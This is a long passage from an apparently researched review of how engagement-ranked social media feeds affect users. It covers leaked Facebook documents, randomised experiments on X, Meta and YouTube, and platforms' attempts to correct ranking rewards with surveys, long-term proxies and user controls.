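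Clegg's complaint about selection identifies a real weakness in the evidence. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, chose which documents to copy, and journalists chose which to quote. Gizmodo's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) includes 37 of the files on ranking but omits two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information. The memos are also employees' arguments, and other employees disagreed with the author of one presentation about ranking in the comments on it.

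### Ranker, producer or user?

In the Facebook case, all three explanations for a worse feed have some support. The effect of the final weight change is evidence that the ranker was promoting harmful posts, and the Polish party's 80% figure is evidence that producers were supplying more negative ones. These two effects reinforce each other. Once parties write more attacks, the ranker has more of them to promote, and a later correction to the weights won't immediately change what parties write.

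The main argument that ranked feeds serve users' own wishes is that people use them more. Cunningham (2023) points out that in experiments, people consistently stay with a platform longer when their feeds are ranked by engagement than when they are chronological. He argues that platforms care about engagement because it helps them keep users. A Facebook employee likewise reported, in a presentation that Cameron and colleagues published, that usage drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off.

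But people can prefer a ranked feed to an unranked one without wanting everything the ranking promotes. Ranking promotes news of a sister's engagement along with a stranger's insult, and people may come back for the family news. That would explain how daily use could improve in 2018 while users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse. To learn whether users wanted the insults, Facebook would have had to remove only the insults and see whether users left. Its last cut to the angry reaction's weight in the ranking was roughly that test.

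Case reports can't show how common such failures are. Employees leak documents about rankings that alarmed them, and companies write about problems after solving them, so a ranking that worked without trouble for ten years rarely appears in either kind of record. The cases also provide little evidence about preference drift, because they describe what the feeds contained and what producers posted, and only occasionally what happened to readers.

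One exception is a comment that a Facebook employee left under the April 2019 report on European parties. The employee had watched their mother become polarised and blamed the ranking. The ranking may have induced this shift, but she was also living through the same elections and watching the same television news as everyone else.

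## Experiments and usage data on what feeds do to users

The Facebook employee who watched their mother become polarised could not know how she would have turned out with a different feed. Randomised experiments come closer to answering that kind of question because they give comparable people different feeds.

These experiments bear on whether an engagement-ranked feed serves what users say they want and whether it changes what they want. The two questions are easy to confuse, but a feed could show people things they don't want for years without changing their tastes, or it could change their tastes and then serve the new ones perfectly.

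### Do users want what the ranking picks?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's feed by comparing its choices with the stated wishes of 806 American users. In February 2023, a browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

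The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers typically varied.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
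| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a user would prefer a random tweet from the ranked feed to a random one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time overall, but only about 45% of the time for political tweets. In Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. A company that judged the ranking by time spent would therefore have missed that it did worse than chronological order on political tweets.

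Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking, mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without shifting the feed further toward the reader's own side. Because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, these results are weak evidence of what a platform could do with all its available tweets.

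The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. People follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed, so some of the ranking's past influence affects both feeds. And the audit covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether users' preferences changed.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether X’s ranking of posts promoted the values that each user held most strongly. They surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Their measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

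The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the ranking's choices among those posts had a slight negative correlation with users' values (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a very small positive correlation for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs (−0.07). This would fit Bier's remark about ragebait. If people reply to argue, the heavy weight on replies could bring them more posts like the ones that provoked them.

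The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded. If that share holds for the 961 labelled actions in their data, the finding rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the mechanism. People's values can also differ from what they want to read about, since someone who cares deeply about nature may open X to read about football.

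### Russell's claim about predictable users

In his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns to change users' preferences to make them "more predictable", because it can then more reliably find things they will click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he linked such algorithms to the resurgence of fascism.

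Many readers accept that a sufficiently capable system could change its users' preferences but doubt that this already happens. They point out that Russell offered little direct evidence, and that changing what a person likes is harder than showing her something she already likes. Any gain from changing her might also be too small to distinguish from noise.

The objection about noise is much stronger for one person's data than for a platform's. Suppose that watching a certain type of video raises a viewer's later click rate from 10% to 10.1%. A system would need about 1.4 million showings in each of two groups to distinguish this reliably from chance. No individual's history is that long, but a platform can easily reach this number by pooling data from millions of people.

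The objection that recommenders have easier ways to improve than changing people's preferences is weaker when the recommender is already good. A poor recommender can improve a great deal by learning what people like now. As it runs out of such improvements, more of the remaining gain comes from changing what people like.

Higher engagement does not necessarily mean that a user's tastes have changed. If a feed recommends a channel about restoring clocks and a woman watches all of it, she may always have been someone who would enjoy it. In that case, the recommendation gave her information but did not change her preferences.

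To confirm Russell's claim, researchers would have to show that feeds change people, that the change makes them easier to predict, and that the ranking favours such changes because they raise its reward. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender changed users in roughly this way. Experiments on real people have mostly tested whether feeds change them at all, and have usually measured political opinions instead of tastes.

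### Ratings that follow the prediction

The most direct evidence about tastes comes from laboratory experiments. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) had people watch and rate a television programme. Beforehand, they showed some participants a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted, and they set some of these predictions artificially high or low. People who saw a high prediction gave higher ratings than people who saw a low one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to think the system unreliable. In a further experiment, ratings moved roughly in proportion to the error in the prediction.

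Participants gave their ratings immediately afterwards, so the result doesn't show a lasting change of taste. It may not show a temporary change either, because a person unsure whether a programme deserves three stars or four might copy the system's rating.

Anchoring distorts explicit feedback. Suppose a viewer would give a series three stars, the system has recorded her opinion as four, and her stated rating moves 30% of the way toward that record, to 3.3. Under the simple update rule with α at 0.1, a rating of three would close 10% of the gap between the record and her real opinion, but 3.3 closes only 7%. Halving the error then takes about ten ratings instead of seven. The record still reaches her real opinion eventually, but a person who rates rarely may never give enough ratings for that to happen.

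### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments on feeds and opinions took place around the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues gave some users a newest-first feed and left others with the usual ranking. The sample included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers expected the newest-first feed to reduce polarisation.

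Switching Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months produced no detectable change in polarisation or other political attitudes. But according to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content.

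These changes in exposure could have offset each other's effects on opinions. More material from untrustworthy sources might make people more hostile, while fewer insults might make them less so. A null result for the combined changes therefore doesn't mean that each one is harmless.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Scimex reports that this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their polarisation didn't change significantly. In a third experiment, researchers showed people less content from sources that shared their politics and again found no detectable effect on polarisation.

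All three put the effect on affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other, at less than 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over forty years. Years of use by everyone could have a larger effect than the experiments measured, because participants answered the surveys after an average of about six weeks and their friends' feeds stayed the same. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations, ten times 0.03, would account for more than a quarter of the growth. A contribution that large is doubtful, because polarisation was rising long before these platforms existed and, up to 2012, grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online.

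Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues later questioned the comparison in the main experiment, according to University College Dublin. From about the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible, and the researchers found that these changes reduced users' views of misinformation. The comparison group's ranked feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual for much of the study. The experiment could have missed harm that Facebook's normal ranking does, and its finding that chronological feeds contain more untrustworthy content may be partly a result of the emergency changes.

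*Science*, which had published the study, accepted in an editorial that the measures may have swayed the conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that the results might differ with another ranking as the baseline, but had not reported these changes. The dispute doesn't overturn the null result for Facebook as it was that autumn, but it weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking doesn't polarise people in ordinary times.

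### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they showed some participants balanced recommendations and others recommendations that favored one side or became increasingly extreme. The recommendations affected what people chose to watch but had little detectable effect on their policy views.

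The researchers controlled the recommendations, so they could separate what the system offered from what viewers looked for. Earlier studies of YouTube had found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which Milli and colleagues cite as a sign that people seek such videos out. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly convert a typical viewer, but because they were short, they are weaker evidence against slow change over months.

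### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested a narrower change that targeted posts expressing hostility toward the other party or toward democracy. A language model checked each political post for eight such attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

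In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. The extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group. X did not take part in the experiment.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The true size of either effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four degrees. Northeastern Global News reports that the version published in *Science* in 2025 found effects of about two points in each direction. Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects with roughly three years of change in national polarisation.

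Another puzzle is that the two treatments had about equal effects, although the first cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. Users may notice an inserted post more than a missing one, or the similarity may be due to chance, given the margins of error.

Reordering also changed how people felt while scrolling. On a 100-point scale, anger fell by about five points when feeds showed fewer hostile posts and rose by about five when they showed more. Surveys after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so this effect probably faded quickly. The researchers didn't follow participants long enough to learn whether the warmer feelings lasted.

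The paper reports no significant effect on engagement. The group that saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in its control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. The experiment was too small to show that these differences were more than chance, or to rule out a loss that would matter to a platform considering the change.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

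Most experiments take a ranked feed away from people who already use one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also gave one to people who had been using the chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the experiment switched half of those people to the ranked feed.

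Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Engagement rose, but party loyalty and affective polarisation didn't change.

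Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. The index moved by 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which is close to zero. A reversal of 0.12 would have been easy to detect, because the group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other and so gave more precise results.

The accounts that people followed may explain the result. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. It also raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%. Of the users who stayed on the chronological feed, 8.0% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers counted, compared with 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed. Switching the algorithm off didn't make people unfollow accounts, so they kept seeing posts from them.

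Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts, and the ranked feed leads her to follow ten more, all activists who post as often as the rest. If she returns to the chronological feed, one post in six still comes from an activist she found through the algorithm. An experiment that begins after she has followed them compares two feeds that the algorithm has already influenced.

This is a feedback loop in users' behaviour that doesn't require the platform's model to learn anything, but it may not be the whole explanation. People who choose a chronological feed might react differently to political posts, perhaps because they care more about controlling what they see. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but not for traits they hadn't measured. Their data on followed accounts also covered only about half the participants.

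In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Widmer, one of the researchers, says that the effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. Longer exposure would not necessarily produce proportionally larger effects, because people follow a limited number of accounts and those most open to persuasion may change first.

### How the null and positive results can both be right

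The table shows how much these experiments differ in what they changed and what they measured.

| Experiment | Change | Tastes, opinions or behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | False predicted ratings | Tastes, as stated just after viewing | Ratings moved toward the prediction |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, three months | Opinions | No detectable change |
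| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, three months | Behaviour | Much less time on the platforms |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted video recommendations, short | Opinions | Little detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved, seven days | Opinions (feelings toward the other party) | About two degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, seven weeks | Opinions | More conservative on policy and news, no change in polarisation |
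| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, seven weeks | Behaviour | More engagement, more conservative accounts followed |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, seven weeks | Opinions and behaviour | No significant change |

Taking a feed away tests whether its effects reverse. If people keep the opinions and followed accounts that the feed gave them, removing it will show no effect, even if introducing it would show a large one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this as a reason for Meta's null results.

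Deactivation experiments are consistent with this, because they remove the followed accounts along with the ranking. People who deactivated their Facebook accounts before the 2018 American elections became less polarised on a broad index. However, much of that effect came from a question about the news they had recently seen, and their feelings toward the parties didn't change significantly. A similar experiment in 2020 appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

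How much the feed changes also matters. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts, which few ordinary ranking changes would do. If the effect is proportional to exposure, a feed with 20% fewer hostile posts would warm feelings by about half a degree. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, that is about 0.02 standard deviations, too small for even the Meta experiments to detect reliably.

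Some opinions are also easier to change than others. Many people have felt the same way about the two parties for decades, but in 2023 they were still forming a view of the latest charges against Trump. Over seven weeks, Gauthier and colleagues found changes in participants' opinions on the newer questions but none in the same participants' opinions on the older ones.

None of these experiments can capture the effects feeds have by changing what people post. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, publishers and politicians keep writing for everyone else's feeds. The Polish party that moved to 80% negative posts, for example, would have kept posting them whichever feed a participant had.

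### What usage data add

Platforms have years of records on millions of people, far more than any experiment can collect. Most studies of these records examine whether recommendations narrow what people consume.

Nguyen and colleagues (2014) followed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers. Over time, the site recommended a slightly narrower range of films. But the range of films people watched narrowed less among those who took the recommendations than among those who ignored them. Those who took them also gave the films they watched higher ratings. Without the second group for comparison, the researchers might have blamed the recommender for the narrowing.

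Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that the music Spotify users played through recommendations was less varied than the music they chose themselves. Users whose listening became more varied did so by relying less on recommendations. Recommendations may narrow people's listening, or people may rely on them when they want something familiar.

In an experiment on Spotify, Holtz and colleagues (2020) gave some users personalised podcast recommendations and others a list of popular podcasts. Personalisation increased listening and made each person's choices less varied, while making people's choices differ more from one another's. Because this was an experiment, the narrowing can be attributed to the recommendations. But it measured only what people played, so it doesn't show whether their tastes narrowed too.

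Research on Amazon book reviews has used a measure called barrier to exit, which estimates how much a customer would have to change her behaviour before the system stopped recommending a category to her. The barrier rose over time, which is consistent with recommenders locking people in, but also with customers' rating histories simply getting longer. If the system takes a simple average of all past ratings, a customer with ten romance ratings needs ten ratings in other categories to bring romance down to half of her history, while one with a hundred needs a hundred. Her barrier rises tenfold even if her taste never changes and Amazon never influences it.

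Suppose a man's listening goes from 10% jazz to 30% in a year. His listening log alone can't show why. If similar people who got randomly chosen recommendations went from 10% to 22%, then about 12 points of his change would probably have happened anyway and about 8 came from his feed. Those 8 points may not reflect a change in taste, since he may play more jazz only because the app offers him more. To check, researchers could later give him and the comparison group the same menu of songs. If he still chose more jazz than they did, the feed would have changed more than the options he was offered.

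### People who train their feeds

Logs are also misleading because many users know the system is learning from them. Suppose a woman would enjoy one video about a celebrity divorce, but clicking on it would bring ten more over the following week. If the first video is worth 1 to her and each of the ten irritates her enough to be worth -0.2, clicking leaves her worse off by 1. So she scrolls past a video she wants to watch, and the system records a lack of interest.

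Cen and colleagues (2024) tested for this with a music player and 750 participants. They told some people that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Nearly half the participants said they also adjust their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignore things they enjoy to avoid getting too many of them.

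Users sometimes avoid clicking on something so that the feed won't show them more of it, and this behaviour can look like preference drift or hide it. For example, a woman might skip a video about a celebrity's divorce because she doesn't want a feed full of gossip. If the platform reduces the influence of each click, she can watch the video without getting many more like it. Her clicks on celebrity news rise, and an analyst might conclude that the new ranking has given her a taste for gossip, when her tastes are the same and only her reasons for clicking have changed. Random assignment doesn't prevent this mistake, because the new ranking did cause the extra clicks.

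Once users know how a feed ranks posts, strategic behaviour also makes it harder to learn their preferences from their feedback. A user who has read X's published weights knows that "not interested" carries a large penalty, and may press it on posts she rather likes to make room for something else. The model then learns to predict that people like her dislike those posts. Surveys avoid part of this problem if participants know that their answers won't affect their feeds, but once a platform ranks by survey answers, participants have a reason to answer strategically.

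## Attempts to correct the reward on live platforms

Platforms have begun to rank content by users' survey answers, despite the risk that people will answer strategically. They have also tried rewarding signals that predict what users will do months later, learning a different reward for each user, and giving users buttons to correct their feeds. Most of the published results come from the companies' own staff, who have little reason to publish fixes that failed.

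### From a few answers to a score for every video

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. In a random share of viewing sessions, Meta asks users to rate how well the video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, but it needs a score for every video it might show to each user.

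Meta reduces each answer to "match" or "no match", then trains a small model to predict which it will be. The small model relies mainly on predictions that the main ranking model already makes for every candidate video, so it can also estimate the chance of a match for videos that nobody has rated.

Suppose people often finish a kind of prank video but seldom follow its maker, and tend to answer "not at all" when the survey appears. The small model learns to predict a low match when predicted viewing is high but predicted follows are few. The ranking formula gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one, so survey answers now help the hand-set weights determine how much each predicted behavior counts.

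Meta compared the model's predictions with those of its earlier rule of thumb:

| | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were real matches. Predicting "no match" every time would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. The survey model is clearly better, but out of 1,000 rated videos, it would wrongly label about 150 as matches and miss about 130 real ones.

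In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Some of the improvement in ratings is to be expected, since Meta trained the model on answers to the same survey. The rise in engagement suggests that people didn't ignore the videos they rated more highly. Meta's post doesn't give the length of the test or any margins of error.

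A survey like this can detect videos that hold people's attention without interesting them, but it can't detect when the recommender has changed what interests them. The man whose feed turned him into a boxing fan, for example, would truthfully give every boxing clip a 5.

### Who answers, and what the question asks

People who answer surveys may differ from those who dismiss them. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, using a second model to predict how likely each person is to answer.

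Suppose TikTok shows 1,000 people a survey asking whether they liked a video. Half are keen to answer surveys, and 20% of them respond. The other half are reluctant, and only 2% respond. If 60 of the 100 keen respondents and 3 of the 10 reluctant ones liked the video, the raw approval rate is 57%. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate counts each keen respondent as 5 people and each reluctant one as 50, which lowers the approval rate to 45%.

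But if the ten reluctant people answered because the video had annoyed them, the weighting multiplies an untypical opinion by 50.

Yu and colleagues found that the correction helped most, as it should, among the quarter of users least likely to answer. When given pairs of videos, one of which had drawn "I don't like it" from these users, the model picked out the disliked one 86% of the time, up from 71%. But they could check this only with people who did answer, so the test gives no information about those who never do. They also acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

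After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. However, the predicted survey answers enter the ranking as extra terms in a weighted sum, so someone still has to choose their weights.

The wording of the survey question also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Meta, compared three questions on a large video platform in 18 countries. The team asked people whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They then added the answers to a model that predicted whether each person would come back the next day.

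The model was right 78% of the time without a survey answer and 83% of the time with the answer about returning. The other two answers made no significant difference. The interest question is almost the same as the one used for Reels, where Meta reports that ranking by it improved retention. That is possible even if a single answer does little to predict whether someone visits the next day.

Bakhshi and colleagues turned the question about returning into a ranking rule. If a model predicts a favourable answer with a probability above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. Below 0.38, it gets a demotion that grows as the probability falls. They chose the lower limit so that about 60% of demotions would be correct, which means that about 40% of the demoted videos would have drawn a favourable answer.

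Complaints clearly fell in a 14-day test, with 1.36% less reported content and 2.6% fewer "not interested" responses. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, so a company that judged the change by sessions alone would hardly have noticed its effect.

Asking users whether they expect to return also moves the reward closer to what the company wants. Someone who regrets watching gossip videos every night may correctly predict that she'll return. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that their results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

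### Stand-ins for satisfaction months later

Netflix's stated goal is lasting enjoyment, beyond immediate engagement (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*). But feedback on lasting enjoyment is delayed. If a system has to wait two months to learn whether a recommendation was good, it will keep making the same mistakes in the meantime.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines early signs with the eventual result. It starts with an estimate of how well a new item will do in the long run, updates that estimate as evidence arrives, and uses it to decide which items to keep trying.

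For example, suppose a platform initially estimates that people will play a new podcast on 5 of the next 60 days, and a forecast based on the first week's listening is 9. If the two are equally reliable, the combined estimate is 7. If the forecast's error variance is three times that of the initial estimate, the forecast gets a quarter of the weight and the combined estimate is 6. The full 60-day result later corrects any early mistake.

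In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, this method did better than both a method that relied on short-term proxies and one that waited for the full result. It can detect a podcast that attracts many first plays but few regular listeners. However, if the long-term reward counts only listening, it would miss a podcast that people play regularly but wish they didn't.

Another approach is to search past records for behaviour that precedes more frequent visits. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a Google study, used this approach to examine increases over five months. It compared users who started with the same visiting frequency, because otherwise almost anything heavy users do would seem to be linked to frequent visits.

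This comparison still can't show whether exploring new subjects makes people visit more often. A man who has just retired may do both because he has more time. Rewarding a recommender for getting other people to explore wouldn't give them more time, so they might not visit more often.

Netflix uses similar proxies to train GenRec, a new ranker built on a language model. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) explain in *GenRec* that long-term measures are noisy and delayed, so separate reward models estimate them from past data. Training gives more weight to viewing that tends to precede return visits, wider exploration of the catalogue or sustained use. Other rewards balance films against games, podcasts and live events to meet business goals, so the final weight combines what is good for members with what Netflix wants to promote.

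In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the company's core metric by 0.006%, which Netflix describes as statistically meaningful at its scale. But the test compared an entirely new ranker with the old one, so it can't be used to tell how much of the gain came from the rewards. Four weeks is also short for a goal defined by long-term satisfaction.

These methods reduce the number of weights that people set by judgement, but someone still has to choose the outcome to optimise. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) sets the weights of likes, shares and comments on a short-video service by how each action relates to later time in the app. It therefore uses time in the app as a proxy for the satisfaction in its title. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) uses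 an algorithm to set the weights so that they maximise a single overall goal, such as retention or growth.

*PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) went further by learning the reward from comparisons. A person or a program picks the better of two histories of use, and the system then finds step-by-step rewards that would explain these choices. If the rewards in one history add up to 3 and those in the other to 2, the first has a predicted 73% chance of being picked.

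The judge in this scheme ranks histories higher when people become more active, which Xue and colleagues interpret as a sign of satisfaction. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users whom the recommender had polarised also became more active, so the same judge would have ranked their histories higher too.

### A separate reward for each user

These systems use one reward formula for all users, although users express their preferences differently. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) cite research in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones, and they propose learning what each user's reactions mean.

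The system tries to guess from a user's reaction which item it showed. Suppose it shows ten kinds of picture equally often, and a woman always clicks on the two kinds she loves and never on the others. A click raises the probability of each of those two kinds from 10% to 50%, while no reaction raises the probability of each of the other eight to only 12.5%. The method treats a reaction as meaningful if it more than doubles the probability of the item shown, so her clicks count. The clicks of a man who clicks on everything don't count, because they leave each probability at 10%.

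A meaningful reaction can express delight or disgust, so the method also needs one signal that is certainly negative, such as a dislike. It scores a meaningful reaction as +1 without a dislike and −1/α with one, where α is the assumed share of bad experiences that lead to a dislike.

If α is 0.2, a dislike counts as −5. Suppose the woman hates pictures of spiders. She presses dislike on 20% of them and quickly skips the rest, and the method treats both reactions as meaningful. The average reward for spiders is then

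0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

The system therefore learns to avoid them, even though each skip counted as +1. But if she presses dislike on only 10% of them, the average becomes +0.4 and the system learns to show her more spiders. Using a single α therefore recreates the problem of applying one penalty to people who respond at different rates.

In simulations for an earlier version, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, learning was slower when dislikes were rarer, but it still succeeded. The formula implies that this success depends on α being reasonably close to the user's real rate.

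The researchers then tested the method on millions of interactions with an image recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people. The table compares two versions of the method with the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negative signal | +7% (0 to +15) | +3% (−2 to +5) | +7% (−25 to +27) |
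| Without one | +0.5% (−7 to +9) | −5% (−9 to −1) | +34% (+14 to +56) |

The version without a negative signal sometimes optimized for strong negative reactions. Maghakian and colleagues' table supports their description of the other version as equivalent to the hand-designed reward, but not the claim in their discussion that it performed better. Matching a carefully tuned reward without hand-setting a weight for every action is still useful.

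The method assumes that a given person expresses satisfaction the same way for all content. This assumption fails for a woman who saves recipes she likes but reads news articles she likes without tapping anything. The researchers acknowledge that real feedback can depend on content, and say the problem has no fully general solution.

The choice of negative signal can also be wrong. A simulation based on Facebook news posts used the angry reaction, which would misrepresent a reader who is angry about police corruption and wants to know more. Personalised rewards can detect that two people use the same button differently, but this version would miss one person using it in two ways.

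### When "not interested" has little effect

Another remedy is to let people correct the feed directly. The best-known test of such controls is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Mozilla collected data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos.

Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals, which the researchers assigned at random, or no signal in the control group. They then counted how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with no signal, the four controls prevented these shares of unwanted recommendations:

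| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to block whole topics, which is reasonable because a person who rejects one football video may still want others. But even the strongest control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. The figures are for YouTube in 2022 and may not apply to its current system.

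A weak response to feedback also affects any rule that depends on penalties, because users may give less feedback. Someone who would have received 100 unwanted videos still gets 89 after pressing "not interested", and may conclude that the button does nothing. If the woman from the celebrity news example reacted by pressing dislike on one unwanted story in 400 instead of one in 200, the penalty needed to keep her break-even point at 50% would double from 10 to 20.

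The same problem affects systems that predict responses. As people stop pressing the button, the model learns to predict fewer presses, and the penalty term shrinks even though the feed hasn't improved. Staff who track complaints from year to year could mistake this for success. The drops in complaints in Meta's and TikTok's live tests are more convincing, because the test and control groups had the same buttons at the same time.

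A stronger response brings back the problem of long memory, since a single accidental press could hide a topic for months. Meta compromises on Reels by having "Show More" and "Show Less" change the scores of a video and similar ones only temporarily, Social Media Today reported. But suppose someone sees 20 unwanted videos a week and presses "Show Less" on one in 200. She presses it once every ten weeks, so an effect lasting two weeks protects her only a fifth of the time.

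### What monitoring can catch

Some failures appear only after a change has been running for months. To look for them, a platform can keep a small group of users, called a holdout group, on the old ranking. It can also run a reversal test, in which it launches a change for everyone and later withdraws it from some users.

TikTok found in long-term reversal tests that an improved version of its survey model raised retention by 0.01%. If 90% of users normally return, a test that checks once whether each person returned would need about 180 million people in each group to detect an effect this small reliably. Platforms need fewer people if they measure the same people repeatedly, but small holdout groups will still miss small effects on retention.

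Holdouts can show whether a change that pleases people at first wears them out later. Like the feed experiments described earlier, they don't measure how a ranking affects what publishers post, because those effects reach users both with and without the change.

A reversal test can also miss effects that persist after the platform withdraws the ranking, as they did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. A comparison group that never received the ranking is therefore better for detecting whether it changed users' tastes or opinions, provided that the platform measures these as well as usage.

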